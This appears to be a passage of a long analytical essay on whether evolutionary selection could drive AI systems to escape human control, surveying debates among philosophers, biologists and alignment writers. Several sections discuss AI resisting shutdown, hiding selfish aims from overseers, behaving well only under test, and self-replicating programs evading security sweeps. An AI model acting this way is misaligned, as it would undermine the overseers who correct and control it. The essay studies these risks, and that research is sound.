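To describe the difference, they use an idea from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who places evolving populations in a "Darwinian space" according to how closely they match the standard case. AI development is far from that case. Developers borrow improvements from competing systems, whereas organisms inherit them from one or two parents. Developers also make large changes by redesigning a system from scratch. Most importantly, they have some idea of what a change will do and can choose which results to keep.

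By the usual biological test, a population is domesticated if people control its reproduction. AI systems are still domesticated in this sense, because people decide which ones to develop and release. GPT-4, for example, did not produce GPT-5 by copying itself and competing in the wild. Boudry and Friederich do not claim that domesticated systems are safe, since an army could breed AI for killing, just as some breeders select dogs for aggression.

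The two philosophers respond to the worry that a market might still produce dangerous systems no company intended by pointing to the history of other risky technologies. Airlines compete fiercely, but flying has become much safer, partly because passengers avoid unsafe airlines and partly because governments regulate the industry. After the 1988 Lockerbie bombing exposed security failures at Pan Am, legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer, despite early predictions that competition would erode its standards.

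These cases show that competition can reward safety, but they involve harms that are easy to see. When an aircraft crashes, investigators can usually find out why. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI has a much wider range of uses, which makes its failures harder for regulators to anticipate, and that even its developers do not fully understand it. They reply that breeders managed without knowing anything about DNA. But a breeder could see whether a dog bit people, whereas a company that buys an AI system may notice only that it does its job well.

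Hendrycks's example of the system that is hard to remove is a problem for Boudry and Friederich's view. The company chooses which system to keep, so the selection is not blind, yet the surviving system is the one that people find hardest to switch off. Boudry and Friederich consider it misleading to call traits selfish when people do the selecting. They compare it to claiming that a cocker spaniel's genes trick breeders by giving the dog floppy ears. They may be right about the word, but the company still cannot switch the system off.

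They also consider a system that hides its selfish aims so that people will keep it. They object that this assumes what Hendrycks is trying to explain, because the system must already be selfish before it has a reason to hide anything. For selection to produce selfishness this way, deception would have to increase gradually over many generations without prompting designers to breed it out, and they know of no compelling reason to expect that. They accept that deceptive AI might cause a catastrophe in other ways.

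They do agree with Hendrycks that if AI systems "go feral" by copying themselves without human supervision, and also vary, blind selection could act on them and would probably produce systems that fight for survival and resources.

### Evolvable AI

Evolutionary biologists have since joined the argument. In April 2026 the journal *PNAS* published a Perspective, a type of article that argues for a viewpoint, by Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry. Müller studies how viruses evolve, and Steels is an AI researcher. Szathmáry is known for his work with John Maynard Smith on the major transitions in evolution, such as from single cells to many-celled organisms. In an announcement by the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, which employs some of the team, the researchers warn that "evolvable AI", meaning AI systems able to undergo Darwinian evolution, may soon emerge. According to the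 abstract, which The Living Library reproduces, evolvable AI could be another major transition, a possible "Life 2.0".

The three researchers separate "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control copying, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without human direction. This is nearly the same as the distinction between domesticated and feral AI. They argue that the dangerous threshold may come before human-level intelligence, because simple organisms can evolve ways around human defences. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) explains one way AI might do this faster than living things. Bacteria can acquire resistance to an antibiotic by taking genes from resistant, unrelated bacteria. Similarly, a language model might work out which function it needs to survive, then find code that provides it and add that code to itself.

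The researchers' most important argument resembles Ellen's point about error correction. Unless a control measure is completely effective, it selects for the systems best able to evade it. In a hypothetical example, a million copies of a self-replicating program are loose on the internet, and 100 of them have a feature that helps them avoid detection. Each sweep by security software removes 99 per cent of the ordinary copies but only half of the evasive ones. The evasive copies make up 0.01 per cent of the total at first, about 0.5 per cent after one sweep, 20 per cent after two and 93 per cent after three. If all surviving copies multiply at the same rate between sweeps, these percentages do not change. The sweeps still greatly reduce the number of copies, but the population that grows back is harder to remove.

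Boudry responded in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, whose title refers to Goethe's poem about an apprentice who enchants a broom to carry water and cannot stop it. Quillette published a version of the essay in May 2026 as *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*. Boudry agrees that feral AI would be dangerous but denies that current methods are bringing it close. Müller and his co-authors had pointed to the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system that repeatedly rewrites its own code and keeps promising versions. Boudry notes that these versions reproduce largely according to their scores on programming tests that people chose. He contrasts this with Tierra, in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Tierra has produced parasites and arms races, but only inside a closed simulation.

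They also disagree about whether dog breeding is a good comparison. The biologists object that farmers select for traits such as milk and fur, which do not affect their control over the animals, whereas developers select AI for cognitive ability, which is what gives people control. Boudry replies that chess programs have become far better than any human player without becoming harder to control. But a chess program can act only on a chessboard, so it is weak evidence about systems that write software and act on a company's behalf.

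The biologists also argue that nobody controls copying once developers publish models for anyone to download and modify. Even if the original developer selects for obedience, later users may select for engagement, for evading filters or for attacking computers. Boudry answers that selection by many people with different preferences is still breeding. Thousands of people bred medieval dogs and crops without a central plan, and the variety of aims among AI users makes it less likely that all AI will develop in one dangerous direction. This is a good reply to the prediction that selfishness will become universal, but it does not rule out a few dangerous lineages. Boudry expects that some AI will eventually go feral, by accident or through deliberate release.

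Boudry and the biologists also disagree about deception, which the biologists say already appears in language models. Boudry thinks it comes largely from training on human writing, because models tend to continue whatever kind of story they are given. He adds that developers retrain models that deceive people, which selects against deception. However, developers can only retrain models whose deception they notice, and the biologists worry that deception prevents people from telling which systems are safe.

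Boudry does not expect feral AI to end the world. He compares it to computer viruses, which have been in an arms race with security software for decades without a truly catastrophic result, and notes that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. These comparisons hold only if the machines are not self-sufficient. A program that spreads through computers needs people to keep the power on and replace broken hardware, so killing them would destroy its own habitat. A self-sufficient machine system would not have that reason to spare people.

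Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, published in *PNAS* in July, appealed to the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is not a reason to delay affordable measures against serious or irreversible damage. The principle supports acting early, but it does not show how likely the damage is, which is what Boudry disputes. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, a letter published in the same journal a week later, argue that regulators cannot act on the difference between breeders and ecosystems until they can test for it. They propose assessing the whole system around an AI model as well as the model's own abilities.

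Other biologists consider a different outcome, in which people and AI merge into a single unit of evolution. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) points to people's growing dependence on AI as an early sign and concludes that the result depends on how societies govern AI. In biology, such mergers usually involve organisms that began separately. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, describes a less familiar route, in which descendants come to inherit parts that their lineage itself produced. This route might better describe any merger of people and AI, because people make the machines.

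### Whether good values can survive competition

Competition could also remove what people value without any system deceiving or attacking them. *The future of human evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) challenges the idea that evolution tends towards better forms of life. It describes futures in which evolution keeps producing complex and intelligent organisation but gradually eliminates every kind of being we care about. For example, minds that spend time on pleasure or art might lose out to minds that only work.

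Suppose two groups start with equal wealth. One reinvests all its returns and grows by 5 per cent a year. The other spends a tenth of its returns on music, leisure and friendship, and grows by 4.5 per cent. After 1,000 years, the second group owns less than 1 per cent of their combined wealth, even though its own wealth has grown every year.

Bostrom argues that under certain conditions the only remedy would be a globally coordinated policy that changes which forms of intelligent life do best. In the example, a rule that everyone must spend a tenth of their returns on things that don't add to growth would make the two groups grow at the same rate. The rule would have to apply everywhere, because if the owners of 1 per cent of the wealth escaped it, they would catch up with everyone else combined after about 960 years.

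Carl Shulman and Paul Christiano are less pessimistic. They argue that agents with almost any long-term goal should do the same thing now, which is to grow and protect their position. A group that loves music and holds half the wealth could reinvest everything for 1,000 years, keep its share, and then spend it on music. It would give up music it could have had in the meantime, but that would be a small loss if it cared mostly about the far future. On this view, competition selects for patience, and patient agents can have good values or bad ones.

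Christiano calls a related idea "strategy-stealing", because a group with good values can copy whatever strategy works for its rivals. If the argument is right, Hendrycks goes too far when he predicts "fitness convergence", in which AI systems that value anything besides their own spread lose out to systems that value only that. A system could value something else and still behave like its competitors until it was safe to stop.

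The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined where this might fail in his July 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?* He wanted to find the hardest version of the problem, in which good values are at an inherent disadvantage. According to a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, he argues that even if people solved alignment, values such as beauty or the prevention of suffering might lose to "locust-like" values that pursue growth and power for their own sake.

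Preventing suffering is hard to postpone. If the fastest way to grow involved creating large numbers of suffering workers, a group that cared about suffering could not copy that strategy and make up for it later. Creating beauty is easier to postpone, but only if the competition eventually ends. If rivals could still seize a group's resources after 1,000 years, the group could never safely stop competing and use those resources to create beauty.

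Much therefore depends on whether defence is easier than attack. One commenter on the talk estimated that letting the locust-like groups expand without restriction might reduce the future's expected value by about 20 per cent. The commenter would want serious countermeasures unless it was clear that groups spread across space could easily defend themselves.

### What they would do about it

Hendrycks ends with three recommendations. He wants more research on AI safety, and he wants corporations and countries to cooperate on an unprecedented scale to remove the competitive pressure. He also recommends not giving AI systems rights for several decades, and not building systems that deserve them, because rights would limit people's power to decide which systems survive.

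Boudry and Friederich focus on keeping people in charge of copying AI systems. They expect regulation, liability and customers' preferences to keep favoring obedient systems as long as people have that control. Boudry supports a ban on agents that replicate themselves in the wild, and if some escaped he would use well-behaved AI to hunt them down. Müller and his co-authors would go further by restricting replication now, treating variants of a model as genetic material, and changing selection pressures so that they do not favor deception. Bostrom proposes global coordination, while patient agents would mainly need to protect their share of resources until competition eased.

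Landry and Ellen would not accept any of these measures as a permanent solution, because they depend on people who can inspect systems, withhold copies or shut down servers, and a self-sufficient machine system could continue without those people. Hendrycks similarly warns that evolution could go on without us. But he thinks people can prevent this by limiting competition and keeping control, and he does not argue that every self-sufficient machine system must be lethal. Boudry and Friederich doubt that selection would take over even in a self-sufficient machine system. They expect a superintelligent AI to plan its own development, as do proponents of a singleton.

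## The view that a capable designer can keep selection out

An AI that planned its own development could also plan against selection. Suppose its builders had managed to make it care about people, and it was a singleton, so no rival could outgrow it. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum argued to Ellen that such an AI would be intelligent enough to see that doing whatever best served its own existence would cause damage that killed everyone. Because it would not want that, it would choose another course. The state of the Earth would then depend on its decisions rather than on which parts happened to spread.

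According to this objection, a variant spreads only if its traits lead to more copies of it, and a single designer could break that link. The smelter software that runs hot turns out more parts, but if the AI had already decided how many smelters to build and which software they would run, the extra parts would sit in a warehouse and the hot version would not spread. The AI could also keep its industry small because, unlike a firm, a singleton has no competitors to lose ground to when it stops growing.

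The commenter added that the first AI might never need to manage the world itself. It could do nothing but design a successor, taking as long as it liked to make it robust. With enough error-correcting codes, the commenter argued, the successor's copies would almost certainly stay intact until the universe ran out of usable energy.

### A goal that outlasts its founders

In a series of essays, Holden Karnofsky had relied on a similar idea, that AI could make societies stable for billions of years. He conceded in Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”* that his account was "pretty hand-wavy", had no in-depth technical report behind it and linked only to informal notes by the physicist Jess Riedel. Riedel, Lukas Finnveden and Carl Shulman later wrote a full report, *AGI and Lock-in* (2023). It first appeared in October 2022, according to the author page *Carl Shulman* on the website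 of its publisher, Forethought, and the current copy is dated a year later.

The three assume AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They argue that people could then fix many features of society for millions or even trillions of years, and that early choices would settle which ones. They favor this view over other pictures of the far future, including one in which Darwinian pressure drives intelligent life to spread through space and evolve towards maximal reproduction, which is close to what Landry expects of machines.

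In their scheme, an institution with advanced AI could first preserve a whole mind, either a digital copy of a human brain or an AI that had discussed many awkward cases with the founders. It could then put new questions to that mind. A written constitution leaves many cases open, and nobody can ask the Bible's writers what they think of a new technology. Error correction would keep each copy of the mind exact, and with copies all over the world, only a global catastrophe or a deliberate act could destroy them all.

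Storing a mind exactly does not prevent drift, because an AI that does useful work has to keep learning. If its values are spread among its habits and rules of thumb, as they seem to be in people, learning might shift them. For a difficult or important decision, the institution would start up a fresh copy of the original mind, which had learned nothing since the founding. Because the facts this copy needed to judge the case might also change its views, the institution would start several copies, brief each one differently, and have them compare conclusions. It would often reset the AI systems that did everyday work and have systems that had learned less supervise them. If a particular argument kept corrupting its AI systems, the institution could keep them away from it or, at the extreme, halt philosophical and technological development altogether.

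The report also discusses selection directly, in a passage on computer viruses that nobody designed. Diseases evolve because genes are sometimes miscopied, but error correction would make copying errors extremely rare in software. AI systems would still diverge as they encountered different situations, but resets would limit this, and supervisors could look for faults that seemed to be copying themselves.

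Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman regard the arguments about storage and defence as solid. They are less sure about aligning the AI in the first place and preventing drift, and admit that they cannot identify and exclude every source of drift. One source is a change in the concepts that a goal depends on. An AI told to protect "people" might one day have to decide whether a digital copy of a brain counts as a person. An AI could also behave well in every test its testers can run, but badly on an input that they cannot produce and it can recognise, such as the factors of an enormous number. They propose supervising the AI whenever such an input appears and inspecting its internal workings, which may or may not be readable. They also wonder whether a highly centralised world would be more exposed to hacking.

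Finnveden and his co-authors are most confident that an institution could last millions of years on Earth, because it could do so by accepting complete stagnation. Leaving aside contact with aliens, they think it is more likely than not that a society could last a trillion years. The economist Robin Hanson, who had criticised Karnofsky on this point on his blog, has described a future in space with much variation and selection among colonies. Finnveden and his co-authors reply that colonies could stay true to the original society if they all had the same stable values.

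The report covers what is feasible and says little about how likely anyone is to do it. Feasibility is enough to rebut the claim that lethal conditions are inevitable. But the report counts a system as aligned even if it makes accidental mistakes, as long as it never deliberately works against the institution, and Landry and Ellen predict harmful accidents that spread. Backups would also protect the institution better than they would protect people. The report points out that an AI civilisation could live through years without sunlight by using nuclear power or stored energy. Most people could not, and nobody could restore them from a copy. An institution that wanted people to survive would therefore have to prevent certain accidents that it could itself recover from.

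### What a control loop leaves out

Ellen told the commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum that the objection assumed an ability that no AI could have. Ellen argued that even a perfectly designed successor would need a control loop to keep its effects in line with its goals, so the plan of acting only once would not avoid the problem. Ellen compared insisting otherwise to beginning a proof by dividing by zero.

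Ellen gives several reasons why no loop could cover everything. Monitoring the side effects of a piece of code takes more code than running it, and the monitoring code has side effects too. Checking a change also takes much longer than making it, so an effect may grow beyond the check's reach before the check is finished. The AI could not halt everything in the meantime, because the checker runs on the same machinery. Whenever the system learned a new kind of thing, the checker would also have to change.

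Defenders of this view can accept the first point, that an AI cannot track all its effects, because control does not require this. A thermostat controls a room's temperature while tracking almost nothing else that happens there. The point about delay is more serious, but it matters less if the AI can wait. Finnveden et al. note that a dominant institution could use very slow and resource-intensive methods of checking, because it would have no competitors to keep up with. It might try a new design in one factory for 20 years before using it in others.

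Some harms, however, appear only at scale. Testing an early refrigerator in one kitchen would not have shown that its gases could thin the ozone layer. Scientists discovered the damage, and governments phased the gases out in time. This is one case in which people corrected a planet-wide side effect, and they depended on the ozone layer themselves.

Ellen maintains that the share of its effects that a system can control shrinks as the system grows more complex. A participant in a later discussion put the idea as a formula:

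y = xᵃ − xᵇ

Here x is the AI's capability and y is its effect on the world, with positive values meaning good. The exponent a sets how fast the AI's power of control grows with capability, and b sets how fast the number of things it must control grows. If b is larger than a, the AI does harm once x passes 1. For instance, with a = 1 and b = 2, an AI of capability ½ does a quarter of a unit of good, while one of capability 2 does two units of harm.

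The formula restates the control inequality without supporting it, but it makes it easier to see what the proponents would have to measure. If control starts with a large lead, so that the first term is 100xᵃ, the AI turns harmful when x reaches 100 to the power 1/(b − a). That happens at a capability of 100 if b exceeds a by 1, but at 10²⁰, which the AI might never approach, if b exceeds a by only 0.1. So even if control always grows more slowly than the need for it, a designer could keep the AI below the threshold. The participant saw a difficulty with this too, since an AI weak enough to be safe might be too weak to stop somebody else from building a dangerous one.

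### The trained child and the sacred cow

Mitchell Porter, a LessWrong commenter, asked Ellen why machines would not use the rest of the solar system. Porter accepted that the physical needs of machines would put pressure on their behaviour, but doubted that this pressure must override everything else. Ellen replied that expecting machines to leave Earth is like expecting an invasive species in Australia to decide to move to another island. A population does not decide anything, and the members that stay behind to use the nearest resources will multiply. This is a good answer if the machines are a loose population, but not if a singleton directs them, because whether a singleton could prevent that kind of selection is the point in dispute.

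Porter then asked why people can toilet-train a child but could not persuade a civilisation of superintelligent machines to stay off the Earth. Much of Ellen's answer concerned evolution. Children depend on adults, so selection has favoured children who listen to them and are unlikely to do terrible things to those around them. A self-sufficient machine would not depend on people and would have no such history. Porter replied that the purpose of alignment research is to supply by design what evolution supplied to children. Ellen agreed that this was the aim, but asked whether engineers could build constraints that would last once the machinery was modifying itself. That restates Porter's question, so this part of the reply does not meet the objection.

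Ellen also argued that a child who refuses to learn only makes a mess on the floor, and that civilisation survives even though some adults never learn. If most of the machines left and a few remained, however, Ellen thinks those few could end human civilisation within decades. This shows that the machines would need a much lower failure rate than parents do, but not that they couldn't achieve one. The few that stayed would also matter less if the others could come back and remove them.

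Porter's second example was India, where most Hindus have long avoided eating cows, although cows would be useful as meat. Another commenter suggested an economic reason for the custom, which lets a family without land keep a cow that grazes on other people's. Ellen replied that Hinduism is only about 4,000 years old, a short time in human evolution. This reply makes more sense in generations than in years, since Landry expects machines to destroy the living world in under 500 years. Four thousand years is about 160 human generations, and Ellen expects machines to reproduce their hardware in days to months. At one generation a month, 160 generations would take a little over 13 years. But the comparison works only if machines pass on their restraint as people do, with changes along the way. A designer who copied the restraint each time from the same checked original would avoid those changes.

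Ellen also pointed out that cows need nearly the same surroundings as people, so keeping the land habitable for people is good for cows too, and cows give milk. This is a real difference, because machines would have to give up more to spare people than Hindus give up to spare cows. How much more depends on how incompatible the needs of machines and people are. Finally, Ellen noted that some people in India do slaughter cows, and argued that among machines nearly every part of the system would have to hold back. A person who eats beef stops growing at adult size, but a group of machines that lived off the biosphere could keep expanding. Again, the argument depends on nobody stopping that group.

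Porter's best suggestion was that a superintelligence could use ordinary engineering redundancy, with many safeguards that would all have to fail at once before anything went wrong. This might keep a society stable for aeons. Ellen accepted that the method works for aircraft software, where conditions are fairly stable and engineers know what they need to protect. But she argued that a self-sufficient machine system would keep learning, and its code and hardware would come to do things that the original safeguards were not designed to handle. She asked how a machine could predict how learning something it did not yet understand would change the way it worked.

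This answer meets the objection, because redundancy protects much less when a single surprise can defeat every safeguard. Resets and a ban on new technology would be one way to avoid this problem, but the system would learn less. Ellen argues that machinery has to change to keep existing, because its surroundings change and its parts wear out. How much it would have to change is uncertain. A system doesn't necessarily learn anything when a worn part is replaced with an identical one, though Ellen doubts that perfect hardware copies are feasible.

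Porter finally asked what feature of the real world would defeat every possible mind, however good its control theory, when it is easy to invent toy worlds in which control succeeds. Ellen answered that control and evolution both work through feedback, but that evolution works across a far larger range of effects than any system can control. Ellen added that anyone who disagreed should first show that selection was simple enough for the machine to model. This reverses the burden of proof, which falls on whoever claims that every possible design must fail. Ellen acknowledged that one reader had found the claim "more asserted than proven".

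### A machine that switches itself off

The commenter who made the werewolf comparison assumed only that the AI starts out aligned, so Landry was wrong to object that the comparison took lasting alignment for granted. Petillo makes the same assumption in *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*. Petillo explained that an AI that was unaligned from the start would probably kill everyone for other reasons, so there would be little need for substrate-needs convergence to explain that outcome.

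Landry also suggested that an AI that discovered it could not stay aligned might give up on people and pursue something else, such as building better versions of itself. That could happen if the AI had other goals, but it does not follow from the discovery alone. People keep caring for elderly parents even though they cannot keep them alive forever.

Petillo's point about timing is more convincing, and Ellen added that selection among the machine's parts might already have removed its ability to shut them all down. However, the argument is in print, so an AI trained on human writing could consider it before leaving the laboratory. Petillo also described a harder case, in which the AI first wants to make sure nobody else builds another one. To do that, it would have to operate on a large scale, which would expose it to the risk it hoped to avoid.

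Another commenter, Dakara, proposed a fixed term in which the AI would help humanity for 20 years and then destroy itself. A proponent replied that some of its parts might want to survive, and that saving the idea of a safe AI was beginning to require many assumptions. Dakara answered that monitoring systems would already have replaced any such parts. It is uncertain whether the monitoring would succeed, but it would have to work for only 20 years, far less than the several centuries in which Landry expects disaster.

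An AI that shut itself down because it could not both last and stay safe would disprove the claim that a self-sufficient machine system must end human life whatever its original values, but it would not show that such a system can do both.

### Unwise or impossible

Porter thought Ellen's points showed at best that the problem was unsolvable in practice, and that claiming logical impossibility weakened the case against building such systems. People and societies have often resisted dangerous temptations, sometimes for generations. That resistance can fail, and Porter supposed that most domesticated species would turn feral within a few generations if returned to the wild. But a superhuman AI might be so much more reliable that we should not expect it to fail even over geological time. Porter would have used Ellen's points to argue that building such an AI was unwise and hubristic.

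Finnveden and his co-authors are more hopeful about solving alignment. But they warn that if developers deploy advanced AI widely before solving it, misaligned systems will probably end up ruling the world, and there may be no time to correct the mistake.

Ellen replied to Porter that practical unsolvability would also be reason enough to do everything possible now to restrict AI companies. The reply is sound, but it would justify restrictions only until somebody found a safe design.

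## Does selection operate inside a single designed system?

Selection could act on the parts that a singleton has to keep replacing, if some kinds left more copies than others. The Price equation, on which Hendrycks based his general argument about AI, shows how selection and repair would combine. Selection enters through the first term, Cov(w, z) / w̄, and repair through the second, E(w Δz) / w̄, because repair alters the trait between a part and its copy.

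Let z be 1 for a part with some growth-promoting change and 0 for any other part, and let w be the number of copies a part leaves in one round of replacement. The average z̄ is then the share of parts that have the change.

Suppose 10 per cent of the parts are growth variants, which leave 1.1 copies each, while ordinary parts leave 1. The average number of copies is 1.01, and the covariance between being a variant and the number of copies left is 0.009, so the first term of the Price equation is about 0.009. Without repair, the variants' share would rise to about 10.9 per cent. If the system finds a tenth of the new variant copies and restores them to the original design, the second term is about −0.011. The net change is about −0.002, so the share falls to about 9.8 per cent and keeps falling in later rounds.

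Half as much repair, 5 per cent a round, would not be enough. The variants would spread until they made up 45 per cent of the parts, at which point selection and repair would cancel out. To eliminate them, the system would have to repair just over 9 per cent a round.

For a trait that a part either has or lacks, the covariance is the variance multiplied by the difference in copies between parts with the trait and parts without it, which here is 0.09 × 0.1. It is zero if all the parts are alike or if variants leave the same number of copies as other parts. A designer can therefore hold off selection by keeping the parts identical, by deciding how many copies to make regardless of how the parts behave, or by repairing variants faster than they spread.

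### Yudkowsky on corporations and nanodevices

Yudkowsky thought designers could do the first of these almost perfectly. In *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007), he was answering Perry Metzger, who had compared getting rid of Darwinian evolution to getting rid of gravity. Metzger held that selection pressure will exist wherever resources are limited and competitors can pass on their characteristics. Yudkowsky replied that this does not settle how much pressure there will be, or whether it lasts long enough to build anything.

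Corporations compete, spin off new companies and go bankrupt, but a spin-off does not closely resemble its parent. Much of a company's character comes from its senior officers, who cannot be copied into the new company. If the resemblance fades within four generations, the effects of selection fade with it. Similarly, a star that burns for longer is more likely to be visible tonight, but later stars do not inherit its longevity. DNA, by contrast, is copied with about one error per hundred million bases in each generation. A gene with a 3 per cent advantage therefore has time to spread over 768 generations, and another gene that depends on it can then arise. Yudkowsky argues that complex adaptations need genes to build on one another in this way.

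Self-copying nanodevices are a harder case, because they could copy their instructions as faithfully as DNA does, or more so. Yudkowsky answers that selection depends on covariance, which shrinks when the copies are nearly identical. The Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology, had proposed encrypting a device's instructions so that changing a single bit would scramble all of them, leaving the device unable to build a slightly different offspring. Each device would also pass on a copy of the original encrypted instructions, so mistakes in assembling its offspring would not reach later generations.

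A reader asked whether a checksum would take fewer resources than encryption. A checksum is a short number calculated from the instructions, and it no longer matches if they change. Another reader answered that damage to the checking routine might leave a mutant that still worked, whereas a device with a damaged decryption routine could not read its instructions at all. With encryption, the damage that would let errors through therefore also stops the device from reproducing.

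Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist who worked on molecular manufacturing, proposed a "broadcast architecture" in which devices have no stored program to mutate and instead follow instructions that a central computer transmits. The devices stop copying themselves when the transmission stops. The central computer and its program still need protection, but protecting one original is much easier than protecting trillions of copies. Merkle and Robert Freitas discussed this and many other designs in their 2004 book *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*.

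Yudkowsky identified one gap in the encryption scheme. A robot arm might fail to place a carbon atom and then build another arm with the same atom missing, although the encrypted instructions never changed. He called such errors "prions", after misfolded proteins that cause other proteins to misfold. He doubted that they would often speed up copying by much, and gave the example of a device that copies itself every 999.99999 seconds instead of every 1,000. A variant with that advantage that began as one device in a million would need about two billion doublings to make up half the population, but after about 270 doublings a single device would already have more descendants than there are atoms in the visible universe.

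A population that has run out of room can have new generations only if its members die. Yudkowsky expected diamond nanodevices to last so long that less than one generation might pass between when they consumed the Earth and when the Sun died. This part of his argument does not apply to self-sufficient machine systems, because mining equipment, turbines and chips wear out. The system would keep replacing them, so it would meet Yudkowsky's requirement that a large share of the population be newly made.

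A commenter on the post noted that Yudkowsky's conditions apply to evolving complex structures, and that a dangerous change might be simple. The commenter imagined nanobots that copy themselves until a separate circuit stops them. One mutation that disabled the circuit would start exponential growth without the nanobots evolving any new abilities. Encryption would prevent this if the encrypted instructions included the circuit's design, but an inherited assembly fault could still disable the circuit. Substrate-needs convergence likewise does not require machines to evolve complex structures. In the smelter example, a small change in a temperature setting was enough.

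Another commenter expected designers to abandon encryption eventually, because a device that must constantly decrypt its instructions and cannot adapt to pathogens or new conditions is at a disadvantage against one that can adapt. This is a serious problem where several kinds of replicator compete, but it matters much less to a singleton with no adaptable competitors.

### Learning as a source of variation

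Ellen (2025) argues in *Deconfusing 'AI' and 'evolution'* that Yudkowsky considered only the smallest and largest possible changes to code, the miscopying of a single unit and the death of the whole organism. In Ellen's view, this leaves out most of the ways code can change, which fall between these extremes and involve adding, deleting or rearranging many pieces at once.

Random miscopying is a poor way to improve code that already works, because most random changes make it worse. Ellen points out that organisms with larger genomes have much lower mutation rates than viruses, and asks why higher error rates did not evolve if errors were so useful. Many organisms instead take in code that has worked elsewhere, as bacteria do when they acquire genes from their neighbours. In a self-sufficient machine system, software could move between machines in milliseconds, without waiting for new hardware.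 Learning would also produce purposeful changes, which Ellen expects evolution to build on.

A reader interested in the proponents' project used information theory to argue the opposite. Selection requires variation, and engineers can use coding schemes to make copying errors as rare as they like. A participant in the project accepted the point about copying but replied that errors also come from interacting with the environment. A small change to an intelligent system's motives might also cause a large change in its behaviour. Ellen asked whether the argument allowed for code that the system learns and for small physical differences between newly made parts.

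Claude Shannon proved the result behind these coding schemes in 1948. It concerns sending a message through a noisy channel, where the goal is for the receiver to get exactly what was sent. A system that learns, however, should end the day with different code from what it had in the morning, and these schemes would preserve the new version as faithfully as the old one. Two factories can also follow the same drawing and produce slightly different pumps because they started with different ore.

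Learning and manufacturing therefore bring variation back, but selection also requires inheritance. Suppose the controller of one water plant learns to run its pumps faster. If the system replaces worn-out controllers with copies of the original program, the change disappears with that controller. If the system collects what its controllers have learned and sends the best version to every plant, the change can spread. As with the faulty dust sensors, the outcome would then depend on whether the system chose the best version by output alone or also measured side effects, such as the state of the river downstream.

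A commenter on Ellen's post proposed keeping the part that makes such decisions fixed. Redundant copies would protect a central controller and its goals, and the controller would direct other machines that could change but were not fully autonomous. Ellen writes that a machine that has stopped learning is, by definition, no longer a fully autonomous AI. But that does not rule out the commenter's design, in which the whole system would keep learning while its core stayed fixed. Ellen's stronger objection is that a controller cannot detect most of the variation in the hardware around it, including the hardware it runs on, though this matters only if the undetected variation affects how many copies the system makes.

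Another commenter doubted that a single entity could evolve. Ellen replied, like Petillo, that its parts form a population. This answers part of the objection, but it does not show that differences between the parts would cause differences in copying, as selection requires.

Ellen thinks that a self-sufficient machine system would contain far more than quadrillions of variants over time, so the chance that none of them has an advantage is close to zero. If a quadrillion variants each had a one in a trillion chance of having an advantage, about a thousand would have one. However, most variants with a small advantage disappear by chance while they are still rare. Yudkowsky notes that a mutation with a 3 per cent advantage has only about a 6 per cent chance of spreading through a population. A system that repaired variants would lower that chance further, and a variant whose advantage was smaller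 than the repair rate would have almost no chance of spreading.

In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry denies that today's AI models have this kind of stake in their own spread. A moth's deceptive wing pattern helps its genes multiply, but a deployed model's future copies do not depend on whether it deceives anyone. Boudry quotes the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler, who notes that machine-learning developers select parameters, architectures and training procedures rather than whole systems. A self-sufficient machine system could be closer to the moth if it copied code from its best-performing machines.

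### Evolution inside a computer

Researchers can test some of these ideas by letting programs copy themselves. The best-known experiment is Tierra, which the ecologist Thomas Ray created around 1990 and described in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991). Ray set aside enough computer memory for 60,000 instructions and put in an 80-instruction program that could copy itself. Each copy received its own processor time and a protected block of memory, which other programs could read but not overwrite. Occasional random changes to the code and flaws in its execution supplied variation. Ray did not specify a goal, and programs that copied themselves more successfully left more copies.

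Parasites appeared early. In one case, a single changed bit caused a program to miscalculate its own length, so it copied only its first 45 instructions and left out the part that did the copying. The resulting program could not reproduce alone, but it could run a neighbour's copying code. Programs immune to parasites also appeared, as did programs that exploited the parasites. In later runs, full self-copiers shrank from 80 instructions to as few as 22 overnight, because the conditions favoured small size.

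To make this possible, Ray had to design a new language of 32 instructions that would tolerate mutation, because ordinary machine code is "brittle" and nearly every random change to a program breaks it. The encryption that Yudkowsky discussed deliberately makes code as brittle as possible. Tierra also had a setting, described in a note as a way to stop evolution, that let a program divide only if its offspring had exactly the same code. This was easy to enforce because the simulator was outside the population and could compare the programs perfectly.

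Tierra began with a program that Ray had written to copy itself. *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) started with random data to see whether anything would begin copying itself. The main experiments contained 131,072 programs, each a string of 64 random bytes. Only 10 of the 256 possible byte values were instructions, and the rest served only as data. In each round, or epoch, the computer joined programs in random pairs, ran each pair as a single program that could rewrite itself, and then split it in two again. The researchers did not reward any behaviour.

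In experiments by Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, self-copying programs took over within 16,000 epochs in 40 per cent of 1,000 runs. Takeovers were about as common without random mutation. Most of the successful programs were not present at the start, since takeovers happened in only 3 of 1,000 runs that lasted 128 epochs. When the researchers added a working self-copier by hand, it took over in 22 per cent of runs of that length. Even a working self-copier was therefore often lost early, sometimes because the program it met overwrote it.

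Whether self-copiers arose depended heavily on the programming language. They also arose in other languages, including one designed for a real 8-bit processor, but never in SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction. The shortest SUBLEQ self-copier the researchers could write was 60 bytes long, much longer than those that first appeared in the other languages. None arose even in a variant of SUBLEQ where 25 bytes were enough. But in both versions, a self-copier that the researchers put in by hand often took over. A designer might therefore choose a language in which self-copying code is very unlikely to appear by accident, but would still have to stop any that got in another way.

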